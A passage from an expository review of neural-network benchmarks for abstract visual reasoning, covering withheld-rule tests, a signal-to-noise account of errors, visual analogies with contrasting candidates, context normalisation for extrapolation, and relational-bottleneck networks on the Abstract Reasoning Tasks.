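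The dataset pairs each of ten relations with each of four attributes, giving 40 pairs. The relations are constant, progression by −2, −1, +1 or +2, addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. The attributes are shape, size, shade, and number or position, which are treated as a single attribute. Every row follows exactly one pair, because the generator redraws the other attributes if they happen to form a pattern.

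Each experiment has four steps:

1. Withhold five pairs at random, with no relation appearing twice among them. Each withheld relation therefore remains in training on three other attributes.
2. Train a network to name the pair that governs a single row, using 10,000 rows for each of the 35 remaining pairs.
3. Remove the layer that names the pair, and keep the vector that the network computes just before it.
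4. Compute this vector for a sample row and two choices, all of which follow withheld pairs, and pick the choice whose vector is closer to the sample's.

Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 different sets of withheld pairs. SCL, which applies the same relation detector to every attribute, made the fewest errors, followed by a vision transformer. WReN and ResNet-50 made more errors but still did better than random guessing, which is right half the time.

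Solvers cannot rely on familiar pairs in these puzzles, because the sample row follows a single withheld pair and the wrong choice follows another. In PGM's held-out triples regime, by contrast, familiar triples can appear beside a withheld one.

The test never requires a solver to recognise constant shape and constant colour as the same relation, because the sample and the right choice always share both the relation and the attribute. When the two choices follow rules on different attributes, a solver may only need to notice which attribute follows a rule in the sample. A stricter version could use constant shape for the sample and constant colour for the right choice.

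A relation can be easy to learn but hard to transfer. On new rows with trained pairs, all four networks made far fewer errors on arithmetic than on the logical relations (AND, OR and XOR). On withheld pairs, ResNet-50, WReN and the vision transformer made more errors on arithmetic than on the logical relations.

### People on the same puzzles

Shang and colleagues recruited 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 130 trials covered 13 combinations of a right and a wrong pair, with ten trials for each. After three practice trials on other rules, each person answered 60 of the trials, with no time limit and higher pay for more accurate answers. For each combination, the researchers also trained ten copies of SCL without either of that combination's pairs and tested them on the same trials.

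People chose the wrong row on 27.0% of trials and SCL on 26.8%. Both also tended to make more errors on the same combinations. The rank correlation between their errors was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the 13 combinations fell in the same order of difficulty for both. SCL's errors correlated more closely with the time people took to answer (0.90).

The correlations between people's errors and those of ResNet-50 (0.34) and the vision transformer (0.27) were too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlation for WReN was −0.67, so it tended to make more errors where people made fewer.

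The near-identical averages depend on which combinations the researchers chose. Over all 15 sets of withheld pairs, SCL's error averaged 16.2%. That figure comes from a different training objective, but ordinary training gave statistically similar results. The 13 combinations were therefore probably harder than average for SCL, and a different selection might have shown a gap between SCL and people. The correlation of 0.62 is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 data points. Its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

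Grouping the human results by the attribute that governs the sample row gives a more detailed picture:

| Attribute | Combinations | Relations | Average error | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | Constant, progression, arithmetic | 18% | 9.7 seconds |
| Shape | 3 | AND, OR, XOR | 27% | 16.6 seconds |
| Position | 3 | AND, OR, XOR | 47% | 16.8 seconds |

People were close to chance on position. On shape, they erred on only 15% and 20% of trials when the wrong choice followed a rule on another attribute, but on 47% when they had to tell AND from XOR. They may often have noticed that shape followed some rule without working out which one. None of the 13 combinations involved size or shade, so there are no human results for those attributes in the study.

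People can solve many of the puzzles with almost no practice, whereas each network trained on 350,000 labelled rows. This comparison doesn't measure how well people handle rules they have never encountered, because most adults have seen things stay the same or increase step by step. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that life experience may have served as a kind of training, and they suggest a new test built on relations that people are unlikely to know.

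The 27.0% figure isn't an upper limit on human ability either. The participants received no feedback during the main test, and people can choose wrongly even when they see the relation. In similar matching tasks, adults who can match by relation sometimes choose the option whose objects look most like the sample's.

### Each rule as a cloud of points

Shang and colleagues then looked for a property of the networks' vectors that would explain their errors. If we treat each vector as a point, the rows that follow one pair form a cloud. A network answers correctly when the sample, from cloud *a*, is closer to another point from *a* than to a point from the wrong choice's cloud, *b*. The researchers adapted an existing theory of object recognition to estimate how often this happens:

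SNR*ₐ* = (signal + bias) / √(1/*D* + overlap)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The terms are:

| Term | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the mean squared radius of *a* | Clouds that are further apart produce fewer errors |
| Bias | *R_b*² / *R_a*² − 1, where *R*² is a cloud's mean squared radius | Errors increase when *a* is more spread out than *b* |
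| Dimensionality, *D* | (Σ*R_i*²)² / Σ*R_i*⁴, where *R_i* is the spread of *a* along its axis *i* | Spread over more directions produces fewer errors |
| Overlap | How far both clouds extend along the line between their centres | More spread along this line produces more errors |

A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has *D* = 10, while one that lies almost along a line has *D* close to 1. High dimensionality helps because random differences in many directions tend to average out, which makes the distances between points more predictable.

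The predicted error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR. An SNR of 0 gives 50% errors, 1 gives about 16% and 2 gives about 2%.

Suppose two clouds are equally spread out, so the bias is zero. If the signal is 0.2, *D* is 50 and the overlap is 0.02, the SNR is 0.2 / √0.04 = 1. Doubling the signal to 0.4 also doubles the overlap, because both depend on the same distance. The SNR rises to 0.4 / √0.06 ≈ 1.63, and the error falls to about 5%. If *D* also halves, the error is about 8%, half the original. A network can therefore improve by moving the clouds apart even if they become flatter.

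SCL did roughly this. Training increased its signal much more than the other networks' signal, but reduced its dimensionality and increased its overlap relative to the signal. The other three networks improved on all three measures, yet made more errors. Signal also best explained which relations were hard for each network. In SCL, for example, withheld progression pairs had the strongest signal and the lowest error.

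The formula closely matched the measured errors of all four networks. But the researchers had to measure the clouds using rows that follow the withheld pairs, so the formula explains errors on those pairs more than it predicts them from training data alone. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a later theory that also links transfer to four geometric properties, supported by evidence from artificial networks and recordings in rats and monkeys.

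### How training shapes the clouds for unseen pairs

The dimensionality of withheld pairs tended to fall as training increased the signal for them. Shang and colleagues propose that the network compresses every row, including rows with withheld pairs, into the directions it uses to tell the training pairs apart.

To test this, they found the 35 directions that captured most of the variation among rows with trained pairs, then measured how much of the variation within each withheld pair's cloud lay along those directions. In SCL, this share rose with the signal over training (rank correlation 0.90), while dimensionality fell as the signal rose (−0.77).

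Compression can help when the directions learned for familiar pairs also separate the withheld ones, but it could hurt when two withheld pairs differ mainly in a direction that training has discarded. This may partly explain why networks do so badly when training includes no rules on an attribute, as in PGM's shape-colour regime.

Shang and colleagues describe the effect as a general mechanism across architectures, but their evidence is much stronger for SCL than for the others. In ResNet-50, signal had an average correlation of only −0.12 with dimensionality and 0.01 with alignment to the training directions. In WReN, the correlation with alignment was not statistically significant. These are also correlations within training runs, so they don't show that compression causes the improvement in signal.

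The researchers also used the formula to train SCL directly. Their SNR loss sums exp(−SNR*ₐ*) over every ordered combination of training pairs in a batch. The exponential gives most weight to pairs whose clouds are poorly separated. SCL's average error on withheld pairs was 16.2% with this loss and 22.7% with prototypical loss, an established method that pulls rows with the same label towards a common centre.

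Compared with ordinary training, the SNR loss produced clouds with more dimensions and less overlap, but no statistically significant change in accuracy. This may be because the loss improves the geometry only for training pairs. Those pairs had an average SNR of 9.66 on new rows, which corresponds to almost no errors, whereas the 16.2% error on withheld pairs corresponds to an SNR of about 1.

### Models that generate the puzzles

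Asking a model to generate the missing panel is a useful way to test withheld rules, because the model can't exploit the answer choices. Work on image generators has mostly not tested withheld rules. Shi, Li and Xue tested their model on unseen types of task in *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025). Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka caution in *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) that their tests of image editors do not establish generalisation to unseen families of rules.

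Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, withheld five of the 40 rule–attribute pairs in their matrix dataset, GenRAVEN, from training. Each puzzle is a grid of integers that give every object's shape, size and colour, and all three rows follow the same pair. The models generate these integers instead of images, and they trained on 4,000 puzzles for each of the other pairs.

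The researchers compared diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole puzzle at once, with autoregressive models such as GPT-2, which generate it one object at a time. The table gives results for some of the best models of each type.

| Measure | Diffusion | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated puzzles in which one rule fits all three rows | 70.9% | 34.6% |
| Missing panels completed correctly, over all 40 pairs | 45.2% | 62.4% |
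| Generated rows copied from training | 0% | 14.9% |

After training, neither family of models generated puzzles in which all three rows followed a withheld pair, although some single rows did. This is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because the models learn to imitate the training puzzles, and a perfect imitation would also contain no puzzles with withheld pairs.

Completing a missing panel is a fairer test because two complete rows show the model which rule to follow. Wang and colleagues report that, on this task, the diffusion models matched or exceeded both chance and GPT-2 on withheld pairs, although GPT-2 did better overall. More training data made little difference to the diffusion models' performance on these pairs.

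The same diffusion network completed 45.2% of panels correctly with one sampling method and 26.1% with a simpler one, so a wrong panel doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to learn the rule.

Wang and colleagues take the absence of copied rows as a sign that diffusion models understand the rules abstractly. But their check compares whole rows, including the position and attributes of every object. With ten sizes, progression by +1 allows only eight sequences of three, from (0, 1, 2) to (7, 8, 9). The training set has 12,000 rows for this combination of rule and attribute, so each sequence occurs about 1,500 times if they are equally common. A model could memorise all eight and still generate rows that differ from every training row in other ways.

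Later work found this kind of recombination in a simpler task. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion models on grids of 36 black or white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black cells. The models generated new grids that obeyed the rule, but mostly by combining groups they had memorised from training.

The rule took longer to learn as the groups got larger, from about 1,000 training steps for groups of two to 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The models did not learn the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. When they began to copy whole training grids depended mainly on the size of the training set and hardly at all on the rule. If the rule is hard enough, a model can therefore begin copying before it has learned the rule.

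## Visual analogies across domains and value ranges

*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) introduced puzzles that require a solver to recognise the same rule on two different attributes. SimplifiedRPM never requires this. Later networks solve about 80% of these puzzles when training includes no rule on shape colour, but they score near chance on the matching PGM regime.

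### A rule shown in one domain and completed in another

A visual analogy problem has two rows of three panels, and the solver must choose the missing last panel of the second row from four candidates. The first row (the source) shows a rule in one domain, meaning a combination of object and attribute such as shape colour. The chosen panel must make the second row (the target) follow the same rule in its own domain. For example, if the number of shapes increases along the source row, the lines may have to get darker along the target row.

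The four rules are progression, XOR, OR and AND, and the seven domains are the same as in PGM. Each puzzle has only one rule, and the attributes the rule does not govern can vary freely. Each of the five regimes has 600,000 training puzzles and 100,000 test puzzles.

| Regime | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Novel domain transfer | 42 of the 49 pairings of source and target domain | The other seven pairings |
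| Novel target domain: shape colour | No rule on shape colour | A rule on shape colour |
| Novel target domain: line type | No rule on line type | A rule on line type |
| Interpolation | Every second value | The values in between |
| Extrapolation | The lower five values | The upper five values |

In novel domain transfer, the network has trained on both domains in every test puzzle, but never on transferring a rule from that source domain to that target domain.

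### Learning by contrasting

Suppose that the source row follows XOR on shape type. The first panel has a circle and a square, the second a square and a star, and the third a circle and a star. In the target row, the first panel has lines at grey levels 1 and 3, and the second has lines at 3 and 5. The candidates could be:

| Grey levels of the lines | Rule that the candidate completes |
|---|---|
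| 1 and 5 | XOR (the right answer) |
| 1, 3 and 5 | OR |
| 3 | AND |
| 5 and 7 | Progression, with both levels rising by 2 |

Hill and colleagues train networks on puzzles in which every candidate answer completes the target row under some rule, so a solver needs the source row to choose between them. They call this learning by contrasting. In the ordinary version of their puzzles, the wrong answers take random values from the target domain, such as grey levels 2 and 9. A network can then ignore the source row and pick the only candidate that fits a rule.

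To test whether networks could exploit this, they trained a source-blind network, which received only the target row and the candidates. Its accuracy was 97% with random wrong answers and 32% with contrasting ones. Guessing would give 25%, so the contrasting candidates probably still have a slight regularity. A context-blind model might miss the shortcut in the random version, because finding it requires the target row as well as the candidates.

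### What contrasting changed

Hill and colleagues' main network encodes each panel separately, then processes the panels in order with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained it with each kind of wrong answer and tested it on both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Regime | Contrasting test, contrasting training | Contrasting test, random training | Random test, contrasting training | Random test, random training |
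|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel domain transfer | 87 | 48 | 70 | 82 |
| Shape colour | 78 | 50 | 51 | 61 |
| Line type | 76 | 45 | 50 | 57 |
| Interpolation | 93 | 45 | 65 | 89 |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 43 | 45 | 44 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 83% and 58% for novel domain transfer on the contrasting test, but later papers quote the 87%.

Learning by contrasting raised accuracy by 19 to 48 points on the contrasting test but lowered it in four of the five regimes on the random test. This is surprising, because random wrong answers should make a puzzle easier for a network that has inferred the rule from the source row. The network's drop from 93% to 65% on interpolation suggests that it had partly learned to choose between candidates that each fit a rule, and did worse when most of them fitted none.

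Training on both kinds of puzzle largely fixed this on interpolation, where scores were 89% on the contrasting test and 87% on the random one. It didn't help on extrapolation, where both scores (56% and 39%) were lower than after training on contrasting puzzles alone.

Hill and colleagues also compared four networks on novel domain transfer, using a test with equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle. All four scored higher with contrasting. WReN improved most, from 72% to 95%, and ResNet-50 least, from 77% to 82%. The recurrent network's score of 90% with contrasting is hard to reconcile with the table above, where its two scores average 78.5%.

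The researchers also examined the recurrent network's internal vectors just before it received a candidate. After learning by contrasting, the vectors for different rules were further apart (an average distance of 5.2, against 4.4 after training with random wrong answers), while those for different domains were slightly closer together. The researchers suggest that learning by contrasting leads the network to represent rules more explicitly. But the standard deviations are about 2, so the difference is small compared with the variation.

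A designer has to know the possible rules to write contrasting candidates by hand. Hill and colleagues looked for ways around this with a symbolic task, in which the rules are functions such as the minimum or sum of a set of numbers. They tested on contrasting candidates throughout:

| Wrong answers in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by hand to fit other rules | 89% |
| Random, keeping only those the network scored highest | 77% |
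| Generated by a second network trained to mislead the first | 62% |
| Random | 25% (chance) |

The 77% accuracy depended partly on random candidates that happened to fit another rule. When the researchers removed these candidates, accuracy fell to 43%, still well above chance.

### Shape colour in analogies and in PGM

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained and tested PoNG on the contrasting version, and other researchers did the same with two more networks:

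- PredRNet, by Yang, You and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Prediction Errors enable Analogical Visual Reasoning in Human Standard Intelligence Tests*, predicts the missing panel's features from the other panels and reasons from the difference between this prediction and each candidate.
- GenVP, by Basioti, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *GenVP*, learns to generate whole puzzles from rules. It solves a puzzle by putting each candidate in the gap and choosing the one that produces the most rules.

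All three networks scored 96% to 98% on novel domain transfer and 95% to 98% on interpolation. The table compares their accuracy in the other three regimes with their results in the corresponding PGM regimes.

| Withheld from training | PredRNet, analogies | PredRNet, PGM | PoNG, analogies | PoNG, PGM | GenVP, analogies | GenVP, PGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on shape colour | 80 | 13.1 | 81 | 12.6 | 79.6 | 12.8 |
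| Rules on line type | 82 | 27.3 | 78 | 16.9 | 76.3 | 17.6 |
| High values | 72 | 19.7 | 68 | 19.9 | 80.1 | 16.2 |

The number of candidates explains little of the difference. If PoNG solved some shape-colour analogies and picked at random on the rest, it would have to solve about 75% of the analogies to score 81% with four candidates. With eight candidates, it would then score about 78%, not 12.6%.

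Contrasting candidates can't be the whole explanation either. Hill and colleagues' network scored 61% on shape colour when both training and test used random wrong answers. A version of GenVP that Basioti and colleagues trained only on correctly completed puzzles scored 58.5% on the shape-colour analogies and 12.7% on the PGM regime. Rule labels don't account for the difference, since PredRNet trained without them.

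Another possibility is that the analogies train networks to transfer rules. Most training puzzles require matching a rule in one domain with the same rule in another, which should favour a representation that works across domains. PGM doesn't require this, because its rules each apply to the same attribute in every row. But practice at transfer doesn't explain why a network would still register shape colour, which in training, as in PGM, can vary only as a distraction.

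The analogies may also be easier because the source row shows the rule in a familiar form. For example, the solver can identify XOR from line type and then only has to recognise which candidate gives XOR on shape colour, the unfamiliar domain. In PGM, the two complete rows show the rule only on shape colour, so the solver has to discover it there. The extrapolation results fit this explanation, since the source rows in that test use familiar values and only the target rows use new ones.

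It is also not certain how unfamiliar shape colour was to the networks. The regime's name refers only to a new *target* domain, so shape colour could have appeared as a source in training, which would have given the networks an obvious advantage. Hill and colleagues describe it as held out from the training data, which suggests that it was not used as a source either.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would train a network on analogies in which the source and target always share a domain, then test it on shape colour with a familiar source. If it still scored near 80%, training on transfer would not be necessary. The other would keep the original training but put shape colour in both rows of the test. A large drop would show that the familiar source row matters. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) adapts Hill and colleagues' task to use two example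 rows, each with its own domain. This version would suit the second experiment because a researcher could make neither, one or both of the example rows unfamiliar.

### The extrapolation challenge

Hill and colleagues' extrapolation regime tests values just beyond the trained range. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simpler test, the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge, which measures how accuracy changes as values move further from that range.

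Each puzzle has the form "A is to B as C is to D", and every panel holds one green square. The squares differ in only one of four attributes: size, brightness, horizontal position or vertical position. If B is two levels larger than A, D must be two levels larger than C. The solver chooses D from seven candidates, so random guessing is correct 14.3% of the time.

Each attribute has 42 levels, and networks train on levels 1 to 7. The test puzzles come in two series:

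- **Translation:** the test uses levels 8 to 14 (Region 2), then 15 to 21, and so on up to 36 to 42 (Region 6).
- **Scale:** the test multiplies the training levels by 2 (Scale 2), then by 3, and so on up to 6 (Scale 6).

### Context normalisation

Webb and colleagues also proposed a method for solving such puzzles, which they called temporal context normalisation. An encoder turns each of the *T* panels in a completed puzzle into a vector. The method then takes the same entry from every vector, *z*₁ to *z_T*, and rescales these numbers relative to one another:

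μ = (1/*T*) Σ *z*ⱼ

σ = √( (1/*T*) Σ (*z*ⱼ − μ)² + ε )

normalised *z*ⱼ = γ (*z*ⱼ − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0.

Suppose that one entry of the vector equals the square's size level. With γ = 1, β = 0 and ε small enough to ignore, four completed puzzles give:

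| Puzzle | A, B, C, D | μ | σ | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 3.5 | 1.12 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Shifted by 35 | 37, 39, 38, 40 | 38.5 | 1.12 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Multiplied by 6 | 12, 24, 18, 30 | 21 | 6.71 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| Wrong answer | 2, 4, 3, 6 | 3.75 | 1.48 | −1.18, 0.17, −0.51, 1.52 |

Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. The part of the network that scores the candidates therefore receives the same numbers for the first three puzzles, but still receives different numbers for the wrong answer.

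This works perfectly only if the encoder's output increases linearly with size. If the output were the square of the size level, the normalised value for A would be −1.20 in the training range and −1.33 after the shift. The encoder has to learn a suitable representation from small values alone. Webb and colleagues found that, with context normalisation, the main direction of variation in the encoder's vectors followed the underlying values almost linearly, and that much of this structure carried over to the test regions.

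### How far the networks extrapolated

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight trained networks. Batch normalisation, a standard method, rescales each value relative to other puzzles processed at the same time.

| Method | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 6 | Scale 2 | Scale 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context normalisation | 99.1 | 77.0 | 61.6 | 77.8 | 48.7 |
| Batch normalisation | 99.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 18.3 | 21.2 |
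| No normalisation | 94.8 | 23.9 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 16.7 |

Without normalisation, accuracy fell close to chance almost as soon as the values left the trained range. Context normalisation prevented most of this drop, but accuracy still declined as values moved further from that range.

The method also depends on grouping the right panels. When Webb and colleagues normalised over five consecutive panels instead of the four in each puzzle, mixing panels from neighbouring puzzles, accuracy fell to 55.3% even in Region 1. They acknowledge that the method requires knowing where one problem ends and the next begins, though many kinds of data have natural boundaries, such as the ends of sentences.

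In Hill and colleagues' extrapolation regime, normalising the source and target rows separately raised accuracy from 62% to 74.2%, while normalising them together raised it to 67.6%. Batch normalisation raised it to 66.1%, so about a third of the improvement from normalising the rows separately didn't require context normalisation.

PoNG includes context normalisation but scored only 68% on this regime, below PredRNet and GenVP, which don't use it. One possible reason is that PoNG splits the six panels of an analogy into three groups. If the panels are in reading order, the middle group combines the end of the source row with the start of the target row. PoNG also has two pathways without context normalisation, which can pass on absolute values.

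### Does the test favour a built-in answer?

Webb and colleagues designed both the test and the method. The test shifts and rescales values, and the method, context normalisation, cancels both changes. A high score could therefore reflect the designers' knowledge of the task more than anything the network learned.

Webb and colleagues reply that the result was far from obvious in advance, because normalisation acts on the encoder's vectors, not on the squares themselves, and no part of the network trained on values outside the first region. Their results for each attribute support this. With the same normalisation, accuracy in Region 6 was 87% for brightness, 77% for size, 57% for vertical position and 37% for horizontal position, so generalisation depends heavily on what the encoder learns. They suggest that position was hardest because convolutional encoders tend to discard it.

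Still, the network did not learn on its own that absolute values were irrelevant. The smaller gain on Hill and colleagues' puzzles, which also include distractions and changes of domain, better indicates how much the method helps on a test built for another purpose.

The same invariance can remove information that a solver needs. If a network normalises each row separately, sizes 1, 2 and 3 become identical to sizes 4, 5 and 6, so it could accept a row that breaks PGM's consistent union rule. Webb and colleagues faced a similar loss when they trained a network to predict the next image of a moving, changing square. They normalised the inputs, then restored the original mean and scale before drawing the prediction, because the network otherwise lacked the information to draw the square at the right size.

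## Abstract Reasoning Tasks: known relations among unseen objects

Abstract Reasoning Tasks (ART) test whether a network can apply a known relation to new objects, whereas the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge tests a familiar object at new attribute values. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) built ART from 100 Unicode characters in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*. A network might learn "same" and "different" from five of the characters and then judge pairs made from the other 95.

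Some networks apply known relations to unseen objects very well. The best ones use a relational bottleneck, a design that passes on only comparisons between objects, not the objects' own features. But several had their perception pretrained on thousands of images of other characters, which affects how their scores should be interpreted.

### Four tasks and 100 characters

| Task | What the solver receives | What it must do | Chance | Training problems with five characters |
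|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | Two characters | Say whether they are the same | 50% | 40 |
| Relational match to sample | A source pair and two target pairs | Choose the target pair with the same relation as the source, which is either "same" or "different" | 50% | 480 |
| Distribution of three | A row of three characters, and a second row with the last one missing | Complete the second row with the same three characters | 25% | 360 |
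| Identity rules | A row with the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and a second row with the last character missing | Complete the second row with the same pattern | 25% | 8,640 |

Webb, Sinha and Cohen withhold 0, 50, 85 or 95 of 100 characters from training. When they withhold any, the test problems use only the withheld characters. For the same/different task they also withhold 98, which leaves two characters for training and four training problems: AA, BB, AB and BA.

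Five characters give 20 ordered "different" pairs but only five "same" pairs, so the researchers repeat the "same" pairs until there are 20 of each kind, which makes 40 problems.

### Why five objects may not teach "same"

A network trained on characters A to E could learn "same" as a list of five pairs: AA, BB, CC, DD and EE. The list is enough for a perfect training score but doesn't cover FF.

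*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2023) proves that a fully connected network can't generalise to unseen symbols in such tasks, however much training data it has. The proof relies on a symmetry between unseen symbols. Suppose the network has a separate input for each symbol in each position, and the symbols F and G never occur in training. Swapping their inputs in the second position then leaves every training example unchanged. The weights on both inputs start out random, so neither arrangement is more likely than the other. But the swap turns FF into FG, so over many training runs the network's scores for FF must have the same distribution as its scores for FG, although FF is "same" and FG is "different".

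Images are a less extreme case, because a new character shares strokes with familiar ones. A network may therefore generalise somewhat, but training on five characters doesn't require it to.

A transformer can escape this symmetry because it represents a symbol in the same way in every position and compares positions with one another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that it generalises to unseen symbols under these conditions:

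- The task consists of a finite set of templates, such as αα for "same" and αβ for "different", and no string fits more than one.
- The transformer has a single, extremely wide layer. Only its final output weights change in training, and the rest stay random.
- The training set is both large and diverse.

With probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−*cn*), the error on any string that fits a template is at most

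*C*√(log(1/δ) / *n*) + *C*√(1/ρ),

where *n* is the number of training examples, ρ measures their diversity, and *C* and *c* are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. To find ρ, take the symbol most likely to appear in examples of any one template, and divide 1 by that probability. With five equally common characters, each appears in two-fifths of the "different" pairs, so ρ is 2.5. Repeating the pairs raises *n* but not ρ, so the second term stays at about 0.63*C*. The theorem helps explain why a variety of objects matters, but it doesn't guarantee success after training on five.

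The same paper shows that transformers need much less data when each attention head has one extra parameter that makes it easier to detect whether two symbols match. It also proves that very wide transformers fail to copy an unseen symbol to their output. ART avoids this copying problem because the solver only has to classify a pair or choose a candidate.

### ESBN: a memory between perception and reasoning

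Webb, Sinha and Cohen built the relational bottleneck into the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It receives the characters as separate images and processes them one at a time:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a vector.
2. The network compares this vector with those of earlier images in its memory. It uses the dot product, a number that tends to be larger when two vectors are more alike.
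3. Each vector in the memory has a label, called a key. The network retrieves a mixture of keys in which the best matches have the most weight, plus a confidence value for the quality of the match.
4. A recurrent network, the controller, receives the keys and the confidence value but never the image vectors. It produces a new key, which the memory stores with the current image's vector.

In an ABA row, the third image matches the first, so the controller receives the first key again. This happens for any characters A and B, so a rule learned on five characters can work on any others.

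In the same/different task, the memory holds only one vector when the second image arrives. The network always retrieves that vector's key, so only the confidence value shows whether the images match. As expected, removing the confidence values lowered accuracy on same/different and match to sample, but not on the other two tasks.

The table gives accuracy (%) on the 95 withheld characters, with and without the context normalisation that Webb's group had introduced for extrapolation.

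| Network | Same/different | Match to sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN, normalised | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| ESBN | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 95.2 |
| Transformer, normalised | 100.0 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 49.9 | 28.0 | 38.6 |

Webb, Sinha and Cohen conclude that human-like generalisation requires a way to bind abstract variables to particular objects, as ESBN's memory does. Their results support this more strongly on some tasks than on others. On same/different, an ordinary transformer with normalisation did as well as ESBN after training on five characters. It fell behind (72.3% against 100.0%) only when trained on two. On distribution of three, ESBN led by 68 percentage points.

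ESBN's bottleneck was also not enough by itself. Without normalisation, ESBN scored 50% on same/different even when the researchers withheld no characters from training, so it had not learned the task.

### How slot attention divides an image into objects

ESBN doesn't have to find the objects, because each one arrives in its own image. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, used a harder version of ART that puts all the characters in one image and shifts each by up to five pixels at random. Their network, OCRA, first has to separate them. (Another network has the same name, so *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this one OCRAbs.)

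OCRA finds objects with an existing method called slot attention:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location.
2. The method creates six random vectors, called slots.
3. Each location divides its attention among the slots and gives the largest share to the slot that matches it best. The shares add up to 1, so the slots compete for every location.
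4. Each slot changes according to a weighted average of the locations, in which those that gave it the most attention count most.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.

The network is given no information about where the objects are. During training, a decoder produces a partial image from each slot and combines these images, and the network learns to make the result match the original. Afterwards, each slot usually covers one character.

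OCRA then extracts two vectors from each slot: *z* for the object's features and *m* for its position. For objects *j* and *k*, it computes

*r*ⱼₖ = (*z*ⱼ*W* · *z*ₖ*W*)*w* + *m*ⱼ*V* + *m*ₖ*V*,

where *W*, *w* and *V* are trained weights. The dot product in the brackets is a single number, and it is the only information about the objects' appearance that reaches the next stage. The position terms show which two places the number describes. A transformer then looks for patterns across all the pairs, such as a match between the first and third places in both rows.

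Slots come out in random order, so without the position terms the network could not match each comparison to its position. This largely explains why ESBN performed at about chance when Webb, Mondal and Cohen attached it to the same slot attention module, scoring 50.0% on same/different and 25.6% on distribution of three.

Slot-Abstractor, by Mondal and colleagues, builds the bottleneck into the attention mechanism. It compares the objects' features to set the attention weights between them, but the information passed between the objects starts out as their positions. It also makes several kinds of comparison in parallel.

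This design needs far less computation than OCRA. A PGM puzzle can contain 144 objects, so OCRA must process about 20,000 pairs, and it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor even when processing one puzzle at a time. Slot-Abstractor could train on PGM, although it did poorly on held-out triples.

### SLOT-DWN: comparing objects bit by bit

Eren and colleagues replaced the transformer with look-up tables, which store an output for every possible input. Their network, SLOT-DWN, reuses OCRA's slot attention module on ART and then works as follows:

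1. Discard empty slots and sort the others by position, from top to bottom and left to right.
2. Compare each of an object's 64 features with five thresholds and write a 1 for each threshold it exceeds. A feature that exceeds three becomes 11100, and the whole object becomes 320 bits.
3. For each pair of objects, send the first bit of both to one table, the second bit of both to another, and so on.
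4. Combine the outputs in further tables, and count the 1s at the end to get the candidate's score.

Each table in step 3 has four entries. These two examples show what it could learn:

| Bits from the two objects | Output if the table detects a match | Output if the table copies the first object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

An unfamiliar character produces an unfamiliar string of bits, but two copies of it should still agree on most of them. A table that compares the two objects' bits would therefore work on new characters. Eren and colleagues argue that the layer encodes how two objects differ rather than what they are. The layer's structure encourages this but can't guarantee it, because a table could also learn to pass on a feature of one object.

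Connecting matching bits helps. Accuracy on the distribution-of-three task fell from 84.4% to 67.1% when the tables learned which bits to use instead.

### Accuracy after training on five objects

The table gives accuracy (%) on the 95 withheld characters when all the characters appear in one image. The GAMR network moves its attention around the image and stores what it finds in memory. The slot transformer uses the same slot attention module as OCRA but has no relational bottleneck.

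| Network | Same/different | Match to sample | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| Slot transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 |
| Slot-Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

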